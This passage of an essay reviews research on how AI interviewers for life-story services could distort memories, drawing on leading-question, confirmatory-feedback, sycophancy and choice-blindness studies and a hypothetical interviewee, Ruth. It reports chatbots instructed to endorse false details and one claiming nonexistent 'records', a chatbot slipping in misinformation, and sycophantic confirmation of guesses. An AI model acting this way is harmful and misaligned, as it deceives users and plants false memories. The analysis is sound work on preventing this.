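| Open questions | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive questions | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Closed questions | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Unrelated, repeated or too long | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Different correct details per interview | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| False details per interview | 2.05 | 3.45 |

The model got about as many different correct details from the children as the students did, with half as many questions. It also drew out fewer false details. (Elsewhere the paper gives different averages for these, 1.73 for the model and 2.84 for the students, without explaining the discrepancy, but the model's is lower in both places.) Sun and colleagues counted open and directive questions as recommended. These made up an average of 29% of the model's questions per interview and 27% of the students', which is not a significant difference. Despite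 its instructions, the model asked only one open question in 40 interviews.

The model led to fewer false details because it asked fewer questions. False details per question did not differ significantly between the groups, and dividing the averages in the table gives 0.19 for the model and 0.15 for the students. Asking fewer questions is still an advantage, because each question is a chance to mislead. But Sun and colleagues observed that the model stopped soon after a child gave some information. A life-story service is meant to keep its users talking for months, so it would lose this advantage.

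The study also can't show whether the model asked the children fewer leading questions, because the coders had no separate category for them. They would have counted "He touched her, didn't he?" as a closed question. One of the paper's examples of a directive question, "What did they photograph?", assumes that someone took photographs. That is harmless if the child has already mentioned them, but the interviewers could also have got the idea from their instructions, which said there might be some.

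The children gave more correct details in response to recommended questions than to the others (1.58 per question against 0.97), but also more false ones (0.18 against 0.12). As with the cognitive interview, longer answers contained more of both. The children were cooperative and had just seen a harmless event, and a person asked every question. Nobody tested later whether the questions had changed what the children remembered.

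In a follow-up, *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with professionals. The result depended on the task. When asked to write the next question for excerpts from interviews, GPT-4 wrote invitations 67.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for psychologists. 3.7% of GPT-4's questions offered the child a choice of answers, compared with 31.4% of the psychologists' questions.

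In live ten-minute interviews with a simulated child, the result was reversed. GPT-4 asked an average of 8.7 recommended and 17.7 non-recommended questions, while psychologists and police officers asked 18.8 and 6.8. About a third of GPT-4's questions were recommended, compared with nearly three quarters of the professionals', although its instructions included "Do not ever ask leading questions". The comparison somewhat favoured the professionals, because most of them had received feedback on earlier practice interviews. The classification methods also differed, as software classified GPT-4's questions and people classified the professionals'. When people rechecked a sample, they disagreed with the software on about a quarter. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

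A model's performance on single written examples is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a conversation. The untrained students are a fairer comparison for a life-story AI than trained police interviewers, because the person asking the questions would otherwise usually be a son or daughter with a list. An old model did about as well as the students.

### What AI interviewers ask adults

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) coded all 428 turns of a voice interviewer that questioned 15 university students about their use of AI. It ran on a version of GPT-4o and did much better at open questions than ChatGPT-3.5 had with the children. Open questions that moved the interview along made up 29.9% of its turns. Only 4.9% were requests for an example or more detail about something the student had said.

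The system was also instructed to ask one question at a time, but it often asked more than one. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained at least two, and students often answered only the first. In a life story interview, an assumption could go unnoticed this way. If the system asks Ruth what Sister Doyle said and how the other nurses reacted, she may answer the first part and never say that she doesn't know whether any other nurses were there.

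Zhang and colleagues did not count closed or leading questions, but they noticed that the system sometimes offered its own opinions. When a student suggested that companies might train staff with AI simulations, it replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes" and then asked about the disadvantages. Another student said the system had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted the leading questions that five AI interviewers, including StorySage, asked in interviews with 450 adults about managing their weight, Asian American identity or using AI at work. Their broad definition included any question that steers the person towards an answer, and they had a language model apply it to everything the interviewers said. On a sample of excerpts, the model agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with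 one another.

The team plotted the counts of leading questions on a chart but did not discuss which interviewer asked the most. It mainly wanted to know whether interviews with simulated people could predict the results with real ones. They predicted the number of leading questions almost perfectly (r = 0.98), and the correlation was still 0.93 when a very small model played the interviewees. This suggests that the number of leading questions depends much more on the interviewer and the topic than on how people answer. All five interviewers ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4 mini, so any differences between them on the same topic must come mainly from their instructions and design, which developers can change.

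The researchers do not treat every leading question as a fault, since some interviewing styles use them deliberately to challenge people. They studied opinions and habits more than distant memories, and did not test whether any question changed what someone remembered.

### GuideLLM and the shape of a life

An interviewer can also influence a life story through its choice of topics. *GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an autobiography interviewer based on the Life Story Interview, a research protocol by the psychologist Dan McAdams. The interviewer covers 23 topics, one per session, including high points, low points, turning points, losses and regrets. Each session has a few prepared questions, such as "Can you identify a turning point in your life". The system also writes new questions based on events it extracts from the conversation. If one name keeps coming up, it may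 ask why that person is important. Another component estimates the user's emotions so that the system can respond sympathetically, and its instructions suggest openings such as "It sounds like you feel...". This wording may suggest an emotion the user hasn't mentioned.

Duan and colleagues first tested GuideLLM on language models playing Barack Obama, the Australian writer Catherine Helen Spence and the fictional Jane Eyre. They report that 68% to 73% of the events GuideLLM extracted were correct, against 12% to 40% for other systems. They counted any event as correct if GPT-4 judged it relevant to what the simulated user had said, so a note that Sister Doyle shouted at Ruth would probably qualify.

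The team also had 45 people talk about a happy childhood memory for eight minutes with GuideLLM and eight with GPT-4o. About 53% said that GuideLLM explored their situation in more depth and did more to help them identify past memories, while 42% chose GPT-4o. More people felt comfortable with GPT-4o (40% against 31%). These ratings would not show whether an interviewer asked leading questions, and one that supplied plausible details might even seem more helpful. One participant said that GuideLLM's text had described the experience in immense detail and "made me feel like I was reliving it". The text may have been accurate, but nobody checked how much of the detail came from the participant.

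Asking about a "turning point" or a "low point" suggests that a life has peaks, troughs and changes of direction. Unlike a question about a barn, it doesn't suggest a fact that could be checked. A film of Ruth's life could show whether Sister Doyle shouted, but not whether the morning was a low point. Some follow-up questions assume more. After a turning point, GuideLLM's list continues with "What changes followed this event?", which assumes that there were some. The question about regret begins with the statement that everyone has failures and regrets, which makes it harder to answer that none come to mind.

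Suggesting a shape for a story might still affect the facts in it. If the system asks Ruth for a low point in her career, she may choose the thermometers because the story is familiar and ends badly. Once she thinks of that morning as a low point, her sister shouting fits it better than the two of them talking quietly in the office, much as broken glass fitted a crash in which the cars "smashed". This is an inference from the eyewitness experiments, and Duan and colleagues did not test it. People also organise their lives into stories without software, and many will already have turning points in mind. A sensible precaution is to ask what happened before asking what it meant, so that Ruth describes the morning in her own words before anyone calls it a low point.

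### How a follow-up becomes a leading question

An AI interviewer can ask a leading question without anyone intending it. Suppose Ruth says that her ward had fourteen beds and the speech recognition software transcribes this as forty. A few minutes later, the system asks how she coped with forty patients. Ruth might correct it, but after fifty years she might also decide that there must have been forty. The same thing can happen when the software infers too much. If Ruth says she "had words" with Sister Doyle and the software interprets this as shouting, it may then say, "You mentioned that Sister Doyle shouted at you. Tell me more about that." This looks like a cued invitation, which guidelines recommend, but it is a leading question because Ruth never mentioned shouting, and it also tells her that she did.

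Follow-ups give such errors many chances to spread. *LLMREI* (2025), a study of an AI that interviews people about the software they need, found that about half of its questions depended strongly on earlier answers. A system's limited memory can make the problem worse. In *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026), six language models asked follow-ups to 54 questions about people's lives. The models saw roughly the last 2,000 characters of the conversation (about 350 words), plus running notes of the key facts. With this design, the model would soon have no access to Ruth's actual phrase. If the notes contained "shouted", it would have no way to check whether she had used that word.

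Telling the model to avoid leading questions won't prevent this, because the model treats the shouting as something Ruth said. Panfilova and colleagues gave their model this instruction and had experts check the follow-ups for leading wording. But "Tell me more about that" would pass any check of wording alone, even if "that" referred to the shouting. The automatic judge that Ivey and colleagues used is given ten turns at a time, so it could also miss an error that began earlier.

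A system also can't rely on users to object. Ivey and colleagues found that people who disliked a question often said nothing to the interviewer but complained in the survey afterwards. Users may find a wrong paraphrase especially hard to notice because being paraphrased makes them feel listened to. In Zhang's study, the students who praised the system's listening pointed to the moments when it restated what they had said.

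Follow-up questions are safer when they quote the person. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) asks ten open questions, reads all the answers, and then asks three to five follow-ups that quote the participant's own words. StorySage could do something similar, since it links each stored memory to what the user originally said. Quotation won't correct a bad transcript, so a system should avoid building questions on names or numbers that it may have misheard. It also must not add details to the quotation. For example, "When Sister Doyle 'had words' with you in front of everyone" quotes Ruth accurately but adds an audience. The system could instead ask, "You said that Sister Doyle 'had words' with you. What happened?" This adds no details and leaves Ruth free to remember the office or to say that she can't.

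## What happens when the interviewer confirms an answer

When the system asked whether the other nurses had seen Sister Doyle reprimand her, Ruth guessed, saying she supposed they had. The system could then treat her answer as a guess, or it could treat it as fact by replying, "Yes, they must all have been watching." Treating it as fact would be confirmatory feedback, an interviewer's signal that an answer is right. Psychologists have studied the effect of this feedback on memory mostly with witnesses who had to guess.

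### Guesses that people later remember

In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and college students nine minutes of a film about a summer camp, then interviewed them about it. Some questions were about things that clearly did not happen in the film. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while a control group answered only when certain. On a later test, both groups judged whether they had seen various details in the film or only discussed them in the interview. Some of the people who had to guess remembered seeing things they had made up. Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect, where confabulation means inventing an answer.

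A mistake in source monitoring would explain this, because people have to picture the scene to guess. The guess also fits what they already believe, because they made it up themselves. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, conclude that inventing a false detail and hearing one from someone else affect memory in much the same way.

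The size of the effect depends on the comparison. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 studies with 1,387 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.61 (like d, g is the difference in standard deviations). But the studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a large effect in the opposite direction to a very large one in the expected direction. The average was 1.12 in studies that compared people's guesses with false details they had never discussed, but only 0.32, not significantly different from zero, in studies that compared people who had to guess with a separate group.

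The questions themselves may explain part of that difference. Asking what logo was on a suspect's shirt presupposes a logo, so it can mislead even someone who refuses to guess. Forcing people to answer may therefore add less harm than the early experiments suggested.

Ruth's "I suppose they did" is a voluntary guess, because the AI interviewer doesn't force her to answer, but this may not protect her. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues showed people a video of a carjacking and asked about details it did not contain. Some participants had to answer, while others could say "I don't know". When the researchers repeated the questions later, people who had guessed voluntarily were more likely to give the same answer than people who had been forced to guess. However, the comparison left out everyone who had used the "I don't know" option, so the voluntary guessers may have been the people who already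 half believed their answers.

People can also come to remember a longer invented episode. Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza showed participants a scene in which a camp counsellor loses her balance, falls and gets a scolding. The interviewer claimed that a prank had caused the fall, and made some participants say what the prank was and who did it. After a week, the researchers found no reliable effect among people they had warned about the misleading questions. After eight weeks, they found a clear effect, even in people who had rejected the prank at the earlier test.

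Chrobak and Zaragoza argue that an invention is more likely to last when it explains something the person really saw. Life-story interviewers often ask for explanations. If the system asks why Sister Doyle was in such a bad mood, Ruth might suggest that a patient had died in the night. That would explain what she saw that morning, and she might later remember it as the reason.

### "That's right"

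In 2001, Zaragoza and colleagues tested what happens when an interviewer confirms a guess. After some invented answers, the interviewer said something like "That's right". After others, the interviewer only repeated the answer and said "OK". A week later, participants had more false memories of the confirmed answers and were more confident about them. Riesthuis and colleagues report that the feedback still had effects one to two months later.

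The interviewer repeated the answer in both conditions, so hearing it again can't explain the difference. Zaragoza and colleagues suggested that confirmation led people to think back over their guesses and work them into their memory of the film. In a 2007 experiment, Hanba and Zaragoza found that people whose answers had been confirmed repeated the same invented answers more often, produced them faster and expressed fewer doubts. A listener would therefore have had more reason to believe them.

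Rich and colleagues extended the finding from details to events. Their participants had to invent events that explained something they had witnessed, and a week later they described in their own words what they had seen. Participants whose interviewer had confirmed their inventions included more of them in their descriptions than participants who had received neutral feedback. This happened again in a second experiment, even though the researchers warned participants about the misleading interview before they described what they had seen. Free description is a stricter test than a yes-or-no question because nobody reminds the participant of the invention. It is also closer to what Ruth does when she tells her grandson about her first day.

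Confirmation made false memories worse in all the experiments, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Riesthuis and colleagues found five experiments on feedback but could calculate a comparable effect size for only one, so they summarized the results in words without averaging them.

### An AI interviewer that endorsed false answers

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of feedback from a language model. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. They had the participants play Pac-Man for a few minutes, then split them into four groups of 50.

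The control group answered no questions at this stage. The second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third and fourth groups got the same questions from chatbots posing as police. The third group's chatbot followed a fixed script and moved on after each answer, while the fourth group's was a generative chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer.

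The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to endorse the false details when participants accepted them, using phrases such as "in line with the evidence". The chatbot often added details of its own. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, repeated that there had been a camera where the robbers left the car, speculated that the camera had filmed their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

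After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone chose any of the three "yes" points for one of the five false details. They repeated the test a week later with the 194 people who returned.

| Group | False answers at once | False answers after a week | Generative chatbot's excess at once | Generative chatbot's excess after a week |
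|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 9.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | | |

These are percentages of answers, not of people. Participants who used the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues sometimes write as if 36.4% of users had been misled, but the number of people who accepted at least one false detail can't be calculated from this average.

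The paper's headline result, that the generative chatbot led to more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, comes from the first day. After a week, the rate was 36.8% in the generative group and 20.4% in the control group, a ratio of about 1.8. The difference shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4 because the control group's rate nearly doubled while the generative group's stayed almost the same.

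Chan and colleagues suggest that the control group may have confused the video with things they imagined or heard about later. The first test may have contributed, because it asked everyone about the false details. For example, it asked whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, so the tattoo may have seemed familiar to the control group a week later. Their memory of the video had also faded, which made guessing more likely.

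### How much of the effect came from the feedback

The difference between the generative chatbot and the control group reflects both the misleading questions and the chatbot's replies to the answers. Comparison with the scripted chatbot separates these influences fairly well, because the scripted chatbot also posed as police and asked the same questions but gave no feedback. Its rate of false answers was 16 points higher than the control group's on the first day and 8 points higher after a week. The generative chatbot's feedback added another 9.6 points on the first day and 8.4 after a week.

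On these figures, the effect of the questions halved while the effect of the feedback held up. That would fit Zaragoza's finding that confirmation has lasting effects, but groups of 50 are too small to be sure. Judging by how much scores varied within the groups, the true effect of the feedback on the first day could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers found it statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04).

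An unchanged average also doesn't mean that every false memory persisted, because some people may have dropped a false detail during the week while others picked one up.

Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3), but this difference doesn't by itself show that the chatbot made people more certain. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 is possible only if answers without a false memory counted as zero. The average therefore rises when more people have false memories, even if nobody becomes surer of them.

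### What the robbery experiment can show about life stories

Of the four outcomes described earlier, Chan and colleagues measured false reports. They did not ask participants what they could picture or where they had learned about a detail, so some may have reported a tattoo only because they trusted a police chatbot that seemed to have the case file. The answers a week later are better evidence of a change in memory, because the conversation was no longer fresh, but people may still have believed what the chatbot had told them.

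The chatbot also misled a participant by contradicting a correct answer and claiming to have evidence. When the participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have" and suggested that the tattoo had been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. Chan and colleagues discuss their results partly in terms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy does not explain this exchange, because a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there was no tattoo.

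A life-story product has no reason to give its model such instructions, and Ruth would be surprised to hear that her interviewer had records of a ward in 1973. She would also be talking about her own life, whereas the participants had just watched strangers rob a shop. The experiment shows that a language model can make false reports more common when its developers tell it to endorse false details, but not how often an ordinary AI life-story interviewer would do so.

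The study by Chan and colleagues offers only weak hints about which users are at risk. People who had used chatbots less accepted more false details, but so did people with more experience of AI in general, and it's hard to see why two such similar kinds of experience should have opposite effects. Chan and colleagues tested 16 characteristics at once, so some of these results may be due to chance. Age made no significant difference, although the result for chatbot use might suggest a greater risk for older users.

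### A chatbot told to slip in falsehoods

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a malicious chatbot could mislead people by mixing falsehoods into an otherwise accurate conversation. Most of the researchers had also worked on the robbery study.

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people each read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They were then split into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. Two groups read a GPT-4o summary of the article, which was accurate for one group and misleading for the other. The last two discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether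 particular points had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared in it, and five came from the misinformation.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. A blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* (2026), reports that their false-memory rate was 2.92 times the control group's. It does not give the two rates, which could be, for example, 5% and 15% or 20% and 58%.

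It is less clear whether the misleading summary increased false memories. According to the abstract, it did, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, a real but modest effect would be easy to miss, so the result doesn't show that written summaries are harmless.

The blog post also describes the chatbot mentioning a false rumour, during a discussion of shoplifting, that government grants for shop security were a cover for surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. As with the question about the barn, the participant could answer without considering whether the rumour was true. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* (2024), Loftus said that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory. She also warned,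 "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them".

In one respect, this is better evidence of memory errors than the robbery study, because the test asked where the information had come from, so anyone who said yes was attributing the chatbot's claim to the article. But participants took the test in the same session, and the articles had no personal importance for them. Ruth would presumably be less likely to mistake a chatbot's claim for her own experience than for something in an article she had just skimmed.

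The two studies also found different effects on confidence. People who discussed an article with the misleading chatbot were less confident in their memories than every other group, even in their memories of points the article did make. The police chatbot had no significant effect on confidence in true memories. One possible reason is that the police chatbot kept telling people they were right, while the article chatbot mainly added claims that didn't match what they had read.

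The group that talked to an honest chatbot matters most for someone designing a life-story service. Both this group and the misled group talked to GPT-4o, but the honest chatbot's group reported fewer false points. What the chatbot said therefore mattered, not only that people were talking to it.

### Do current models confirm answers without being told to?

Researchers have mostly approached this question by studying sycophancy, a word they use for several kinds of behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) brings together tests of three of them. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. The second measures how often it repeats the user's opinions. The third checks whether a model giving advice reassures the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or leaves the question's premise unchallenged.

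Models change their answers under light pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which the question "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers, averaged over seven tasks. The experiment dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how often current models do this. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also says that measured rates change substantially when the user phrases a claim as a question instead of an assertion. Ruth's hesitant "I suppose they did" might therefore get a different reply than a firm "They all saw it" would.

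Longer conversations can make models more agreeable. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models answered multiple-choice questions after a user had stated a wrong opinion. The researchers counted only questions that a model was clearly able to answer correctly. All three models agreed with the wrong opinion more often when it came up over several rounds than when it came up once. A life-story interview has many more rounds, but Ruth is telling the system about her life and has no reason to argue with it.

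A friendly character may add to the problem. Companies tend to present their AI interviewers as warm companions, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) links agreeable characters to sycophancy. In its test, 13 models respond to 4,950 opinions, both as ordinary assistants and as one of 275 characters. Many prompts ask the model directly whether it agrees. Ruth will seldom ask that, so the test covers a narrower range of replies than she would get.

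The most serious evidence from real conversations is in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which analyses the chats of 19 people who had severe delusional episodes while using chatbots. It finds that the user and the chatbot strengthened each other's false beliefs over time. These people had submitted their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so their chats can't show what happens to typical users. Ruth's supposition about the other nurses is also an ordinary guess, not a delusion. But the same loop could occur on a small scale if the system agrees with her guess, she repeats it more confidently, and the system agrees again.

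None of these tests measures how often a model confirms somebody's guess about their own past. There is an obstacle to adapting them, because most need a known right answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses this measure:

sycophantic capitulation rate = (correct judgements the model gives up after a false counter-claim ÷ all trials) × 100

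When Ruth talks about her ward, the system has only her account to go on, so it has no correct judgement of its own to give up. It should accept most of what she says, since challenging her about the thermometers would be rude and might make her doubt a true memory. But it should not sound more certain than she was.

Current models probably do this some of the time. The interviewer that Zhang and colleagues studied agreed with a student's opinion about AI training without being instructed to, and StorySage's model wrote emotions into its text that users had not expressed. But neither case involved an interviewer confirming a memory during a conversation, and no one has measured how often AI life-story interviewers turn guesses into facts this way.

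### Warmth without confirmation

An interviewer can be kind to Ruth without confirming her guess. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, notes that a model can be polite without endorsing a false premise, and that tests of surface agreement may not distinguish the two. The table shows five possible replies to Ruth's remark that she supposes the other nurses saw.

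| Reply to Ruth | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Thank you for telling me about that morning. What happened next?" | Acknowledges her and leaves the guess alone |
| "It's fine not to be sure. What do you remember yourself?" | Keeps her doubt and makes room for "I don't know" |
| "What a wonderful detail!" | Rewards her for supplying the detail, without saying that it is true |
| "Yes, they must have seen it all." | Confirms the guess |
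| "Of course they did. Nurses in those days were used to being told off in public." | Confirms the guess and appears to give independent evidence |

The first two are acknowledgements, and the last two are confirmations. The middle one, praise, is harder to classify because it contains no claim about 1973 but may encourage Ruth to offer more details, including guesses. The police chatbot combined praise with confirmation, so Chan and colleagues' results can't show what praise does on its own.

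*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions that separate sycophancy from ordinary social warmth: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply worse by the standards that should govern it. The fourth reply meets all three. Ruth offers a guess, and the system moves towards it and claims something that neither of them knows to be true. The first reply responds to Ruth without shifting towards her guess.

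The last reply in the table may be the most persuasive, because a remark about what nurses were used to sounds like knowledge. "That's right" would sound odd from software that had never been on the ward, and Ruth might laugh it off. The remark about nurses concerns hospitals in general, though, and the model would probably have made it whether or not anyone saw Ruth that morning. A reply that her answer "fits what you told me before" is similarly weak evidence if the earlier statement was also a guess or came from the system's own notes.

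Agreement does less harm when Ruth corrects something. If she says, "No, I think she took me into the office," a system that agrees will at least drop the audience from the story, while one that keeps to its notes could do more damage. Otgaar and colleagues describe three studies in which adults watched a video of a child's kidnapping and were then told that parts of it had not happened. A single suggestion had little effect, but repeated suggestions led people to leave those parts out. If an AI interviewer kept returning to the shouting after Ruth had mentioned the office, it might discourage her from mentioning the office again.

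The safest rule is for the system to keep Ruth's degree of certainty in both its replies and its notes. If she only supposes something, the system should not reply as if she knows it. A careful reply does little good if the system writes "other nurses saw" in its notes and leaves out "I suppose".

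## Summaries that misstate what the person said

After her first session, Ruth read in the summary that Sister Doyle had shouted at her in front of the other nurses. If a question had included those details, Ruth might have reminded herself that the interviewer was never on the ward. But the summary presented them as her own account, and people have little reason to check what they believe they said an hour ago. Because a text doesn't fade, Ruth may even trust the summary more than her memory if she remembers the morning only vaguely.

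On the other hand, Ruth knows her own words better than she knows anyone else's, so she might notice the change. Cochran (2015) described both possibilities and tested them in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, a thesis supervised by Elizabeth Loftus.

### Choice blindness

Kevin Cochran's work grew out of research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that something presented as your choice isn't what you chose. In an early experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reports that people noticed only 26% of these switches. Some justified their choice with details that appeared only in the rejected photograph, such as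 earrings.

The same thing happens with text written by AI. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people read pairs of AI responses and choose the better one. Each person was then shown a rejected response four times, labeled as their choice, and had to explain why it was better. They missed 91% of the switches. But they had only just read both texts and had no personal stake in either.

People may be more careful with facts about their own lives. Melanie Sauerland and colleagues asked people how often they had done things like shoplifting or cheating in an exam, then altered two of their answers, for example from "never" to "sometimes". Participants missed about 15% of the alterations in the same session and 36% a week later, and did worse when the question was vaguer. Harald Merckelbach and colleagues raised two of each person's ratings of how often they had symptoms such as unpleasant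 thoughts, and 63% of participants accepted both changes. A week later, these people rated the altered symptoms higher than the others. Ruth would probably notice a false claim of theft in a summary, but she might miss an exaggeration of how harshly someone spoke to her, which is more like a symptom rating.

### Altered answers and a switched face

In 2016, Cochran, Rachel Greenspan, Daniel Bogart and Loftus published two experiments on whether altering people's accounts of an event also changes their memories of it. They found that people often fail to notice that someone has altered their earlier account, and that their memory may then change to match. They coined the term "memory blindness" for this.

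In the first experiment, which Cochran's thesis describes in full, 180 students watched a slideshow in which a thief steals a woman's wallet. About 15 minutes later, they used 15-point scales to answer ten questions about details such as the thief's height. After another break they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points, so an answer of five feet ten might now read six feet. He also asked a follow-up question about each answer, such as what brand the thief's jacket was, to make the students think about it. After a last break, they answered the original ten questions again.

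On average, the altered answers moved about one point towards Cochran's version, a quarter of the distance Cochran had moved them. When students changed an altered answer, they moved it towards Cochran's version 81.5% of the time. Their other answers showed no such drift. However, Cochran chose the direction of each alteration at random, so some alterations brought an answer closer to the truth. The experiment shows that reading an altered account changes what people report, but it does not measure how much less accurate they become.

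Cochran told half the students that the answers they were reviewing came from another participant. If people trust their own accounts most, these students should have changed their answers less. The two groups changed about equally on one measure, and the students who thought they were reading someone else's answers changed more on the other. Cochran suggests that some of the students who were told the answers were their own noticed the alterations, but he could establish only that between 4% and 36% of all participants had some suspicion.

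This is evidence against the idea that a wrong summary misleads people more because it seems to be their own account. But the finding may not apply to Ruth. The "other participant" was a credible witness because they had supposedly watched the same slideshow. An AI interviewer witnessed none of Ruth's life, so she may find its false detail much more believable when it seems to come from her.

The second experiment used faces. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* reports that 379 people took part. They watched slides of a man stealing a car stereo, then tried to pick him out of a lineup of six. The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* explains that some then saw the face they had picked, some saw another face from the lineup, and a control group saw none. Those who saw a face had to explain why they had chosen it. Everyone later chose from the same lineup again.

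More than half of the people who saw the wrong face failed to notice. Of these, 54% picked someone different the second time, compared with 13% of those who noticed. Scientific American treats the 54% as people who adopted the false face, but it includes everyone who changed their choice. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, report that 57% of those who missed the switch and changed their choice picked the false face:

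0.54 × 0.57 ≈ 0.31

About 31% of the people who missed the switch went on to choose the false face, compared with the 20% expected if they had all switched at random to one of the other five faces. Still, more than two thirds of them did not adopt it.

### Does noticing protect memory?

The gap between 54% and 13% suggests that noticing an error protects people, but noticing might only be a sign of a good memory. The researchers did not control who noticed, and someone who remembered the thief's face well would be more likely both to spot the switch and to pick the same man again.

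*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested whether poor memory explains why people miss alterations to their own answers. In the study, 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, then saw their ratings with three of them altered by three points. They noticed about 41% of the alterations. The researchers then told them that some ratings were wrong and asked for the originals. Participants remembered the exact rating for 52% of the alterations they had noticed and 43% of those they had missed, a difference that was not significant. Participants gave the altered rating in fewer than 3% of cases.

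Poor memory therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the difference was in the expected direction and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. *Choice Blindness as Misinformation*, a University of California, Irvine thesis, also compared people who noticed a switched lineup face with people who didn't, and found no differences in their behaviour or personality.

The size of the alteration matters too. Lotta Stille and her colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and asked them to mark on a scale how much they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers used hidden stickers to alter three answers, then discussed the answers with each person. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers. Most assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only eight people suspected tampering. The corrected alterations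 were larger on average than the accepted ones, so a small change of tone in Ruth's summary may be harder to catch than a wrong hospital.

When participants accepted an altered answer, they later moved towards it 68% of the time, counting shifts as small as "no" to "don't know". They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers. But the final questions came straight after the discussion, so some people may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just defended. Even when participants corrected an altered answer, 64% of the corrected marks ended up closer to the false answer than their first marks had been, usually by a small distance.

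Most likely, a good memory helps people notice errors, and noticing an error gives them a reason to reject it. To test whether noticing an error protects memory, researchers would have to point out the error to a random half of participants. If it does, a good checking screen would protect Ruth's memory as well as her book; otherwise, it might correct only the book.

### *State v. Lawson*

Cochran and colleagues discuss a murder case in which a witness reviewed her earlier answers to leading questions and later became certain of them. According to the Oregon Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Lawson* (2012), someone shot Noris and Sherl Hilde at a campsite in Oregon in August 2003. Noris died, and Sherl was critically injured. Earlier that day, they had found a man named Samuel Lawson using their tent, and he had apologised and moved.

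Two days after the shooting, a detective visited Mrs Hilde in hospital. She was heavily sedated and had a breathing tube, so she could only nod or shake her head. He showed her a set of photographs that included Lawson's, and she shook her head when he asked whether she saw the person who shot her. He then asked whether she had seen the attacker earlier in the day, whether the attacker had been in their tent and whether he drove a yellow truck, as Lawson did. She nodded each time. In early September, she told police she had not been able to see the attacker. Later that month, she said she had seen him briefly, but again did not pick out Lawson's photograph.

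On 1 October, a detective went over Mrs Hilde's answers to the leading questions with her. She didn't remember the interview in which she gave them, but said she now believed the attacker was the man from their campsite. At the trial two years later, she said she had no doubt and that she "always knew it was him". The jury convicted Lawson. The Oregon Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2012, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014.

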